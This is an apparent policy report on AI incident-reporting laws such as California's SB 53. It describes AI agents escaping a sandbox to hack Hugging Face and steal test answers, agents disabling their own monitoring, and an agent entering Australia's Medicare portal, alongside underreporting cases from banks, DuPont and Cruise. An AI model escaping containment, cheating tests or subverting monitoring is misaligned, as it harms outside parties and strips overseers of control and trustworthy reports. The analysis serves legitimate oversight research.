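*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which OpenAI measured how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test used agents, which are programs that let a model carry out tasks with little human direction. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and had confined the agents to a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown flaw, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, all without being told to, as far as anyone knows.

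Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible. California later alleged that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents accessed five customer datasets but did not affect its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

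SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. A lab has to report if unauthorized access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model leads to death or bodily injury, or if a catastrophe occurs, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The breach injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, so none of these three applies, even though OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

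The other kind covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The table gives the main arguments about the breach, most of them from Arnold and Llerena.

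| Part of the definition | Why the breach might meet it | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques | The agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers | They may simply have used every available means, and early public accounts didn't show whether they had hidden their efforts |
| Used against the developer, to subvert its controls or monitoring | They broke out of a sandbox that OpenAI had built to hold them | The party they attacked to get the answers was another company |
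| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior | OpenAI wanted to measure hacking inside the sandbox and hadn't planned for an attack on a real company | It was a hacking test, with the usual filters off |
| Demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents carried out a real cyberattack without instructions | The damage was small and a long way from mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss |

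Arnold and Llerena conclude that the law arguably didn't require a report. A lab must report only if all four parts of the definition apply, and each part is open to dispute. If a lawyer gave each part an independent 70% chance of applying, the chance that all four applied would be only 24%.

California took the narrow reading and said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). So the law, which legislators wrote with frontier AI in mind, did not cover the first known case of unreleased AI models attacking an outside company on their own.

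The argument about catastrophic risk seems somewhat stronger than Arnold and Llerena allow. As CSIS notes, the state bills cover cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with minimal human control, and most also cover loss of control over a model. The breach was a small example of all of these. But whether it "increased" the risk depends on the baseline. The agents were presumably just as capable the week before, so the breach may have revealed a risk without adding to it. A lab could reach different answers by comparing the risk with that of its previous model or with what its staff had believed a month earlier.

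State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom was wrong to veto his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have come closer to covering the breach, because its definition included a model acting on its own without a user's request and didn't require deception. But it also applied only to incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument against reporting.

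A later case fits SB 53 better. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. The agents had literally subverted the company's monitoring, but a lawyer could still argue that they hadn't deceived anyone, or that a few missing alerts don't demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe.

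### The conclusion before the evidence

Governments collect incident reports partly to find out whether models are becoming more dangerous. When a model has hurt nobody, SB 53 requires the lab to report an incident only if it already demonstrates increased danger. Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, because it often takes more information to tell whether a model was deceptive or the public is at greater risk, and the report is supposed to provide that information.

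Pelham's engineers could establish the basic facts of the April escape in an afternoon by reading the log. They might need months of experiments, and perhaps evidence from other labs, to find out whether the model had tried to deceive them and whether its successor would do something worse.

To see why, suppose there are four labs and two possible explanations for escapes like Pelham's: some test environments are leaky, or the latest models share a dangerous tendency to break out. Experts initially give the shared tendency a 10% chance. If it exists, each lab has a 60% chance of seeing an escape in a year. If it doesn't, each has a 20% chance. A lab that sees an escape should raise its estimate from 10% to 25%, which hardly demonstrates that the tendency exists. If all four labs see one, and the escapes are otherwise unrelated, an official who knew about all of them should put the chance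 at 90%. But each lab knows only about its own escape, so none has to report it and the official doesn't hear about any of them.

The form adds to the problem because a lab must state why the incident qualifies. To report a harmless escape, Pelham would have to put in writing that its model deceived it and demonstrated an increased risk of catastrophe. Most company lawyers would look hard for a reason not to send that. Pelham also initially decides whether to report, using logs that only it can see. California could take a position on the Hugging Face breach because the two companies had already made it public, but the state can't dispute a lab's decision not to report an incident the state has never heard of.

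### The case for a narrow law

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for responding to demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones and for leaving companies room to experiment. Its main worry is that large developers have to file summaries of their internal risk assessments every quarter, even when nothing has changed, which could turn into "bureaucratic sludge that buries insights into true risks". The paper doesn't discuss the threshold for incidents, but the same worry would apply to a broad one, and Gailmard and colleagues raised it about broad duties.

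There is also a political argument for SB 53's threshold. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that largely followed what companies were already doing became law. With a lower threshold, SB 53 might have failed as SB 1047 did, and California would then have had no incident reports.

The political argument is hard to test, but the argument about volume looks weak for escapes. OpenAI has told California investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If six labs each reported 80 such events a year, the state would receive 480 reports, or about two per working day. A small team could sort through those, as long as the law didn't also require labs to report every automated alert.

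A narrow threshold would also make more sense if the reports were demanding. Arnold and Llerena point out that the current forms require so little information that the laws could cover many more events, and that legislators could reserve narrow categories for longer disclosures. They are right about the paperwork, but it is probably the smaller part of the burden that reporting places on a lab.

Reason itself predicts that SB 53's computing threshold will become outdated, because algorithms often double in efficiency about every 16 months. At that rate, developers could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today with an eighth of the computing power in four years, and SB 53 would no longer cover the result. California's technology department recommends updates to the threshold each year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

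### Writing a better trigger

Under Arnold and Llerena's proposal, deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but reports would no longer be limited to events involving one or the other. Labs would have to report a stolen model or a loss of control even if nobody had been hurt. They would also have to report events that were unexpected, showed advanced ability in fields such as biology or hacking, or exposed a security failure. An agency could revise the list as it learned more, because events that are surprising this year may be routine next year. The amendment OpenAI requested in August would have covered the breach as well.

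A lab can still claim that an event didn't surprise it. It would have less to argue about if the law required it to report a plain fact, such as whether a model had used a computer system that its developer had not authorized it to use. OpenAI could have answered that question about Hugging Face as soon as it understood the logs, and Pelham could have answered it in April.

This wording has a loophole, though, because the developer decides what to authorize. If Pelham gave its test models free access to the internet, a model that went online wouldn't have escaped. Pelham would then have fewer incidents to report than a more careful lab that restricted its models' access. To close the loophole, the law should also cover any use of a system without its owner's permission. The attack on Hugging Face would count as an incident under that rule, regardless of what OpenAI had allowed its agents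 to do.

Legislators would also have to decide what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, asking when an incident begins and ends and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. An official could count the Hugging Face breach as one incident or as many as 700.

A better trigger wouldn't improve what the reports contain. Arnold and Llerena, drawing partly on questions from the researcher Stephen Casper, set out what someone would need to know to judge the breach: how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether the prompts put the agents under strong pressure to succeed, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. None of these questions is on the state forms. The sentence "the model left its test environment" can describe an escape from a well-secured sandbox or a flimsy one, though the first would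 be much more alarming as evidence of what the model can do. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to set the contents of reports and to investigate when a report isn't enough.

They also suggest that a lab could send a simple notice while it is still dealing with an incident and a full report afterward. This would help with the timing problem. Pelham could give the date and the bare facts within three days and answer the detailed questions within, say, two months. It could give its opinion about catastrophic risk last, once it had some evidence. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports.

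Arnold and Llerena also warn that labs may skimp on risk assessments they have to report, as Pelham did with its tests, unless the law sets a minimum standard. SB 53's summaries seem vulnerable to this because they cover "any" assessment the lab makes.

### What California got by subpoena

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since tried to compel OpenAI to hand over some information that SB 53 didn't require it to report. His office announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued the company on November 16. The suit relies on two broader laws, one against unfair and deceptive business practices and one against public nuisances.

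The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed protections from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also cites other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including some on foreign government databases that hold health information.

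No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the breach and had strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the attorney general.

According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but told investigators about more than 80. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public knew of about a third of them. They may count different things, since the counting rules are unsettled, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

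The state got little beyond the number. The complaint says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with already public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A subpoena can ask for anything relevant to an investigation, which is far more than a four-line form asks for, but a company can contest what it has to produce. Nearly seven weeks after serving this one, the state still didn't have an account of most of the 80. Bonta also knew to investigate only because the breach was public, and he would have had no reason to subpoena Pelham about its April escape.

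The complaint asks for court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the business practices law. The total depends on how the court counts violations. Each defendant could owe $200,000 if the court counted one violation for each of the 80 losses of control, or $2.5 billion if it counted one for each of a million misled users. A lab deciding how much to publish about its safety practices can't easily tell how large a penalty it is risking.

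The lawsuit could lead other labs to disclose less. Boone notes that the complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, such as the October case of agents disabling their monitoring and a later research report on how more capable models are harder to supervise. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that while reporting stayed mostly voluntary, companies that offered information would face more scrutiny than those that didn't. Requiring every lab to report would reduce this disadvantage. Still, the state's central accusation is that OpenAI misled people about how safely it worked, and California could hardly overlook that to encourage other companies to be open.

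### California's plan to strengthen the law

On November 18, two days after the lawsuit, Governor Newsom's administration published recommendations for new legislation. They follow from *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued in September. Earlier that month he had signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the two bills on outside auditors. Gillian Hadfield, who has argued for regulatory markets, was one of four outside experts who advised on the recommendations.

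*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes California's plan. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and outsiders would test models during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more safety incidents and show that they could shut their models down. In an emergency, the state could order a shutdown. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

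Several of these ideas had failed before. The legislature removed mandatory external evaluation from SB 53 before passing it. A duty to be able to shut models down was one of the most controversial parts of SB 1047, and CSIS concluded from its survey of laws up to June 2026 that the idea had lost traction. The Hugging Face breach and dozens of other incidents then seem to have changed what California's government was willing to propose, though the state learned about many of them from the companies' announcements rather than through SB 53.

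The announcement doesn't say which incidents labs would have to add to their reports. The wording will matter more than the number of categories. If reporting under the new law again depends on whether an event demonstrates a greater risk of catastrophe, labs will be able to leave out the next breach for the same reasons as the last one.

The proposal on outside testing would do more about models like Pelham's, since testers would see them during training even if nothing had gone wrong. To set the cap on self-improvement, the official would need to know how much of Pelham's research its model already does and what Pelham would do if she limited that work. A wider incident form couldn't answer the second question because it is hypothetical.

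None of this is law yet. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. The federal government may try to stop him. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House has since asked Congress for a national law that would override them. Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework, or at least to let states exceed the federal minimum.

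New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses the definition that, as California interprets it, did not cover the Hugging Face breach. New York's new office can make rules, so it may be able to clarify what counts as deception or a material increase in risk before a lab there has to decide for itself.

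## Whether firms report truthfully: evidence from other industries

New York can clarify which events labs have to report, but that won't help much if a lab leaves out the worst part of an event. Firms in other industries have had to report bad news about themselves for decades, and some have left out the worst part. To check whether a report is true, investigators need separate evidence of the same event, such as a trading loss, a patient's medical file or a video.

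Nobody can study a false report that no second source contradicts, so dishonesty may be more common than the known cases suggest. But the scandals at the chemical company DuPont and the driverless-car company Cruise became famous because those firms misreported, so they can't show how often firms do. Studies of many firms are better for measuring that, and two of the most useful are about banks and hospitals.

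### Banks that were short of capital

Regulators require a bank to hold capital, money from its shareholders that can absorb losses, in proportion to the risks it takes in trading. Outsiders can't easily measure those risks, so regulators let large banks measure them with their own models. The standard measure is value at risk, a loss that the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A bank that reports a lower figure can hold less capital. To discourage underreporting, regulators count exceptions, days when a bank loses more than the figure it reported. Under the international rules then in force, the required capital was normally three times the value at risk over ten days. The multiplier rose once a bank had five exceptions in a year, and reached four at ten.

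Suppose a bank's true figure is $100 million a day and it reports $70 million. If its daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, it will lose more than $70 million on about 13 trading days a year instead of two or three, so the regulator will almost certainly notice. But even at the maximum multiplier of four, the bank would need only $280 million in capital, while an honest bank with a multiplier of three would need $300 million. The penalty also arrives late, perhaps when the bank can raise capital more easily. The bank would also face closer supervision, which is probably the greater deterrent.

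Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks take advantage of this, using 497 quarterly observations on 16 large commercial banks from 2002 to 2013. A bank that reports its risk accurately should have about 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The banks averaged 0.54 over the whole period, but 0.09 in the calm years from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 during the financial crisis, from 2007 to 2009.

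The crisis could explain that jump without any dishonesty, since prices moved more than most models had predicted. So the researchers compared each bank with itself at other times, and allowed for whatever affected all banks in a given quarter. When a bank's equity capital was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, an increase about twice the size of the overall average. Extra risk-taking can't easily account for this, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher figure, and its losses should still exceed that figure on only one day in 100.

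A bank that is short of capital might just have a bad model. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the fifth exception. A bank with four exceptions has good reason to report carefully, because a fifth would bring extra scrutiny, while a bank that already has five has less to lose. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. Some of that difference could come from models that were still failing, but model quality is unlikely to drop so sharply at exactly five.

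The link between low capital and understated risk was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress, which was when regulators most needed accurate figures. Banks could probably understate their risk without entering a false number, because they choose the assumptions about how much prices will move. The reported risk of banks with little capital responded less to recent market swings.

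Regulators can sometimes catch understated risk before losses occur. Several banks often share one large loan, and each estimates the loan's risk separately. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loans. The gap was greater for large, risky and opaque loans. A government could use the same method on AI by asking each lab and an outside tester to rate the risk of the same model separately, then looking for labs whose ratings are consistently lower than the tester's.

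### Harm that hospitals missed

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) could check hospitals more directly, because it had already identified cases of harm in a national sample of patients discharged in October 2008. All of the patients were on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people. HHS OIG then asked the hospitals for their incident reports on those cases. Its 2012 report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that the hospitals' systems had captured only 14% of the cases.

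Concealment doesn't seem to have been the main reason. According to *Most hospital errors unreported, HHS says*, hospital administrators put 61% down to staff not seeing the event as something to report. The rest were events that staff usually report but hadn't this time. Either way, a government that relied on the incident reports would have missed six cases of harm for every one it heard about.

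The HHS inspector general repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in July 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, investigators found 299 harm events among 770 patients. Hospitals had missed 49% of them, down from 86% in the earlier study.

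The newer figure includes events that hospitals found through other kinds of surveillance as well as through incident reports. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that medical record reviews flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. The large apparent improvement may therefore mean that hospitals became better at finding harm without their staff becoming much better at reporting it. Hospitals were also no more likely to capture severe events than temporary harm, so it would be wrong to assume that staff overlook only trivial cases.

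Even fewer of these events reach the government. *Hospital 'harm events' slip through the cracks, HHS OIG finds* (Early, 2025) reports that hospitals had to tell an outside authority about only 15 of the 94 events they had captured, or 16%. If hospitals capture 51% of harmful events and must report 16% of those, officials would learn of only about eight in every 100, even if every hospital followed the rules.

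Nursing homes often fail to report even events that are hard to overlook. A September 2025 study listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* found that they failed to report 43% of falls in which a Medicare resident suffered a major injury and went to the hospital. The hospital has its own record of each such patient, which the nursing home can't alter, but that record deters underreporting only if someone routinely compares it with what the nursing home reported.

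### What DuPont didn't tell the EPA

From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make the nonstick coating Teflon. A 1976 law requires chemical companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when they learn that a substance poses a substantial risk to health or the environment. EPA (2005) announced a settlement over DuPont's repeated failure to report such information, which it had obtained between 1981 and 2004. DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty, the largest of its kind in the agency's history, and to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. The company admitted no liability, and a spokesperson said it had interpreted the reporting requirements differently from the EPA (*DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades*, 2005).

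In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used thousands of internal documents to work out what DuPont stood to gain from polluting. By 1984 its executives knew that PFOA was toxic, didn't break down and built up in human blood. That year they learned it had entered the water supplies of nearby communities. They discussed giving up the chemical, burning off the waste or carrying on as before. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in total at 1984 values. DuPont carried on without one and doubled production.

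DuPont eventually paid more than $1.1 billion in fines, settlements and related costs, most of it in 2005 and 2017. Discounted to 1984 at the interest rates of the time, that total was about $100 million. The incinerator therefore made financial sense only if DuPont thought its chance of getting caught was above 19%.

Shapira and Zingales think the executives put the chance lower than that, because DuPont was caught only after several unlikely events. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took a case against one, and found a passing reference to PFOA among tens of thousands of documents. DuPont's staff wrote candid emails before they understood that opponents in court could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The lawyers then put settlement money into a health study of about 65,000 people,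 which led to findings that linked PFOA to six diseases. If these four events were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all four happening was about 6%.

This calculation probably understates the risk DuPont ran, because the secret could have come out in many ways. Each was improbable, but the executives had to worry about all of them. Shapira and Zingales also can't tell what probability anyone at DuPont had in mind. Their result for the reporting duty is more secure because it doesn't depend on the chance of detection. At the same interest rate, the $16.5 million settlement over unreported information was worth about $2.3 million in 1984, so even an executive certain of paying it would have found it much cheaper than the incinerator.

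DuPont also weakened the reports it did make. It used different names for PFOA in different filings, which made the filings harder to connect. When its tests found more of the chemical than its own safety guideline allowed, it raised the guideline from 1 part per billion to 150. It replaced its own laboratory with an outside one whose raw results were half as high. When company scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the health effects further, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

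EPA's *2004 Complaints and 2005 Prehearing Exchange for E.I. DuPont de Nemours* shows that four of the eight counts in the settlement involved information that the agency obtained only after it had begun its case. DuPont later paid another $3.3 million for failing to report possible health risks from its chemicals, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

Other chemical companies had also failed to report studies. When the EPA offered an amnesty in 1991, they sent in 11,000 overdue studies, about four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined, according to Shapira and Zingales.

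### Twenty feet missing from Cruise's report

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

A federal order required Cruise to report such a crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within one day and update the report on the tenth day. The form asks for a description of what happened before, during and after the crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, from September 2024, Cruise didn't mention the dragging in its reports of October 3 and October 11. It first described the dragging in an update on November 3.

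More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise had hired the firm to investigate and filed its findings with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). In the briefings, Cruise staff played or tried to play a video of the crash, and planned to let it "speak for itself". Internet problems probably stopped some officials from seeing the end of the video, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. One employee told the lawyers that a colleague had said "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask" after attending the briefing for California's Department of Motor Vehicles.

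The omission couldn't last long because too many other people had the facts. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the day it filed the incomplete report. It also showed the video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments and discussed the dragging with them. The Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned about the dragging from another government agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

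It is less clear whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. After reviewing more than 205,000 documents and conducting 88 interviews, none of them with the regulators, the law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence didn't establish an intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude and a fixation on correcting news stories that had blamed Cruise for the first collision. In November 2024 Cruise accepted a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial, but the investigation Cruise had commissioned still reached a milder conclusion than the charge Cruise later accepted.

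Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine and a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA. It also offered $75,000 to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services. After the CPUC asked why it shouldn't pay more, Cruise agreed to the maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it had withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). These fines came to about $2.1 million, but losing its permits hurt Cruise much more. It paused operations across the country, and its chief executive and several other leaders left.

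Cruise then reviewed all its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them. Those four crashes were at low speed and involved no severe injuries, so Cruise had less to hide, and its incomplete descriptions may have been partly a habit.

### Why pilots report themselves

US aviation has a reporting system with a much better reputation. According to AOPA, a pilots' association, the government set it up after the investigation of a 1974 airline crash revealed that people in aviation weren't sharing what they knew. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules for pilots and punishes those who break them. In 1976 it signed an agreement with the space agency NASA to create the system, according to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report mistakes and hazards. Boldmethod, a pilot-training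 site, puts the total at more than 1.5 million reports.

The reports go to NASA instead of the FAA, which can suspend a pilot's license. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes NASA as a third party. NASA can't punish pilots, and it removes names before it shares what it has learned. A pilot can therefore report flying at the wrong altitude without admitting it to the FAA.

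Pilots who report also get limited immunity. Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction, climbs 500 feet too high and files a report within ten days. If the FAA finds out about the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it waives the punishment. The law firm Shackelford explains that the waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. The FAA can therefore still punish the cases it has the most reason to punish. This resembles the reduced fine for self-reporting in Kaplow and Shavell's theory, except that the pilot doesn't have to confess to the enforcer to qualify.

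The waiver helps only pilots who think the FAA might catch them, and they often have good reason to think so. Controllers can see on radar when an aircraft strays from its altitude, and airliners have a second pilot and crash-resistant recorders that automatically store flight data and cockpit sound. The crew doesn't choose what the flight data recorder stores and can't change it afterward. After an accident, immunity no longer applies and pilots have the strongest motive to lie, but investigators also have the best evidence for checking their accounts.

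The number of reports is weak evidence that the system captures most mistakes. AOPA says pilots often file to get the waiver, so they may be more likely to report mistakes that someone else could have noticed. Some pilots probably also file reports that aren't very useful, like the banks that report innocent transfers to protect themselves. To measure what pilots leave out, researchers would have to compare the reports with radar or recorder data, as the inspector general did with hospital records.

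### Evidence the firm doesn't control

Few of the firms in these cases needed to invent anything, unlike the auditors in Gujarat who reported passing readings for plants that had failed. The banks could choose favorable assumptions, hospital staff decided that events didn't count, and DuPont could argue over the meaning of "substantial risk". Cruise described its crash but left out that the car then dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. A lab could do the same under SB 53, by arguing over "materially increased catastrophic risk" or by describing an escape and leaving out what the model did next. In each of the past cases, a source that the reporting firm couldn't fully control exposed the gap.

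| Who reports | What can contradict the report | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Trading losses larger than the reported figure | Up to a year |
| Hospitals | Patients' medical records | Years, in special studies |
| DuPont | Internal documents and emails | About two decades |
| Cruise | Video, and city officials who had seen it | About two weeks |
| Pilots | Radar, colleagues and flight recorders | Often immediately |

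AI incidents differ in whether anyone outside the lab has evidence of them. If a lab's agents attack another company, as in the Hugging Face breach, the lab should expect the truth to come out because the victim has its own evidence. But the only record of Pelham's April escape was in Pelham's log. An agent that turns off its own monitoring, as OpenAI's did, can leave even the lab without a complete record. For events that stay inside a lab, the government is in the position the EPA was in before the lawsuits.

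Labs could keep logs that work like an aircraft's flight recorder. Every night, Pelham's computers could send the state a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from that day's logs. The code wouldn't reveal what the logs contained, but if anyone at Pelham later changed or deleted a line, the logs would no longer match it. Software keeps these logs automatically, which makes them harder to avoid than the paper trail at DuPont, where a company lawyer held workshops on what not to write down. Pelham would still decide which activities its software logged, so the state would need to set a minimum list.

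A regulator should also get the raw evidence and compare it with the firm's account. NHTSA could easily prove the omission in Cruise's written report because it had the company's video. The report alone described a crash in which the car simply stopped.

Capability reports are easier to check than reports of past events because an outside team can rerun the tests. The team can do this if the lab has to save a copy of the model and give the team access, but labs today are not reliably required to do either.

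### Fines, delay and the loss of a license

A penalty deters a false report only if the firm expects to pay it soon enough for it to matter. DuPont paid a record fine for not reporting, but only 21 years after its 1984 decision. AI labs may profit from silence much faster. A lab that hides an escape for six months could use that time to complete a funding round or release its next model, and a fine three years later wouldn't undo either.

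California's maximum penalty of $1 million is less than half of what Cruise paid in fines, and the largest labs are far richer than Cruise was. Cruise's main loss was its permits, but California can't punish a lab this way because labs don't need a license to train or release a model. The federal government showed in June 2026 that it can use export controls to take a model off the market, but labs can't know whether it would do so over an incomplete report. The emergency shutdown power that Newsom's administration has proposed would give California a stronger threat, but it is designed for dangerous models rather than false reporting.

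Shapira and Zingales warn that larger penalties can give a company more reason to suppress information, because it has more to lose if the truth comes out. They would rather increase the chance of detection. One of their proposals is to let insiders sue polluters on the government's behalf and keep part of the money (*qui tam*). This seems well suited to AI labs, where several engineers usually know things about an incident that no outsider does. SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers, but it doesn't pay them. The Cruise case suggests that protection alone may not be enough. More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging, and the company still sent NHTSA two incomplete reports.

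### Many small events or a few large ones

Regulators can catch a bank that understates its risk because the bank makes a new prediction every trading day. A single day of losses beyond the predicted limit could be bad luck, but 13 such days in a year are very unlikely to be.

Some AI reports could work the same way. Suppose Pelham tells the state that its agents try to get around their restrictions in one of every 10,000 sessions. If that is right, an outside reviewer who examines 50,000 randomly chosen sessions should find about five attempts. If she finds 15, the figure is almost certainly too low, because a true rate of one in 10,000 would produce 15 or more in fewer than one in 4,000 such reviews. Labs run enough agents to make this practical. They would have to state the rate in advance, as banks do, and give the reviewer access to the sessions.

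Statistics are little help with rare events. If Pelham reports two serious escapes in a year, the official can't calculate whether there was a third. A bad forecast can also go unnoticed in calm periods. The banks in the study had very few exceptions before 2007, so any tendency to understate risk would have been hard to spot, but they had many once markets became turbulent. Similarly, a lab's estimate of how often its agents misbehave could look accurate until the lab gives them a harder task or a new model.

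Firms also have more to lose by admitting to a large event than a small one. Aviation therefore offers immunity for honest mistakes but relies on recorders and investigators for accidents. A similar split would suit AI labs. The state could waive penalties for near misses that a lab reports promptly, while requiring logs and an outside investigation whenever a model harms someone or enters a system without the system owner's permission. Labs currently get no waiver for reporting a near miss, and no agency automatically investigates serious incidents.

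### Who receives the report

Pilots can trust NASA with their reports because it can't punish them. The state laws don't give AI labs a recipient like that. California's Office of Emergency Services isn't an enforcement agency, but it can pass a report to other parts of the state government. New York's new office is part of the state's financial regulator. California's attorney general has already quoted OpenAI's own disclosures in a lawsuit, so a lab that saw this has good reason to expect that an honest report will be used against it.

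The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests unreleased models and can't penalize a lab, could receive the reports, as NASA does in aviation. There are so few labs that removing their names wouldn't protect them, so a lab would also need a legal promise that nobody could use its report to punish it. The promise would have exceptions for deliberate violations and serious harm, as it does in aviation.

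A neutral recipient also shouldn't be the only one who hears about an event. Cruise's omission came to light because agencies had received different versions and at least two of them talked to each other. A government could create a similar check on AI labs by letting victims and the labs' cloud providers report the same incidents. Whoever reads the reports also has to be independent of the firm. In West Virginia, a state official who signed an agreement with DuPont about PFOA later joined the consulting company that DuPont hired to carry it out. The same conflict could easily arise with AI, because experts who can judge a frontier model have few potential employers outside the labs.

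Pilots also file their own reports without needing the airline's approval, and it would be easy to let engineers at AI labs do the same. Because there are thousands of these engineers, NASA's method of removing names would protect an engineer better than it would protect a lab. The incentive would have to be different, though, because a pilot reports partly to avoid government punishment, while an engineer who had noticed Pelham's April escape would mainly need protection from Pelham.

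## Whether labs know enough to report and governments can use what they receive

Even an engineer who can safely report Pelham's April escape must first know that it happened, and someone in government must then understand her report. Both steps can fail. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website, and the prime minister's office did not learn of it for 92 days.

### From Medicare to the prime minister

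Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance, Medicare, had a web portal where researchers could look up total spending on treatments and medicines. In November 2026 the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline based on them.

OpenAI had asked the agent, which ran on an internal model without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, Canberra time, it got into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Other accounts date the breach to June 18, probably because it was still the 18th in the United States.

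| Stage | Canberra dates | Length | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it | June 19 to August 12 | 54 days | OpenAI didn't know |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | August 12 to September 10 | 29 days | OpenAI chose to wait |
| From the email until someone saw it | September 10 to 11 | 1.5 days | Government handling, and OpenAI's choice of inbox |
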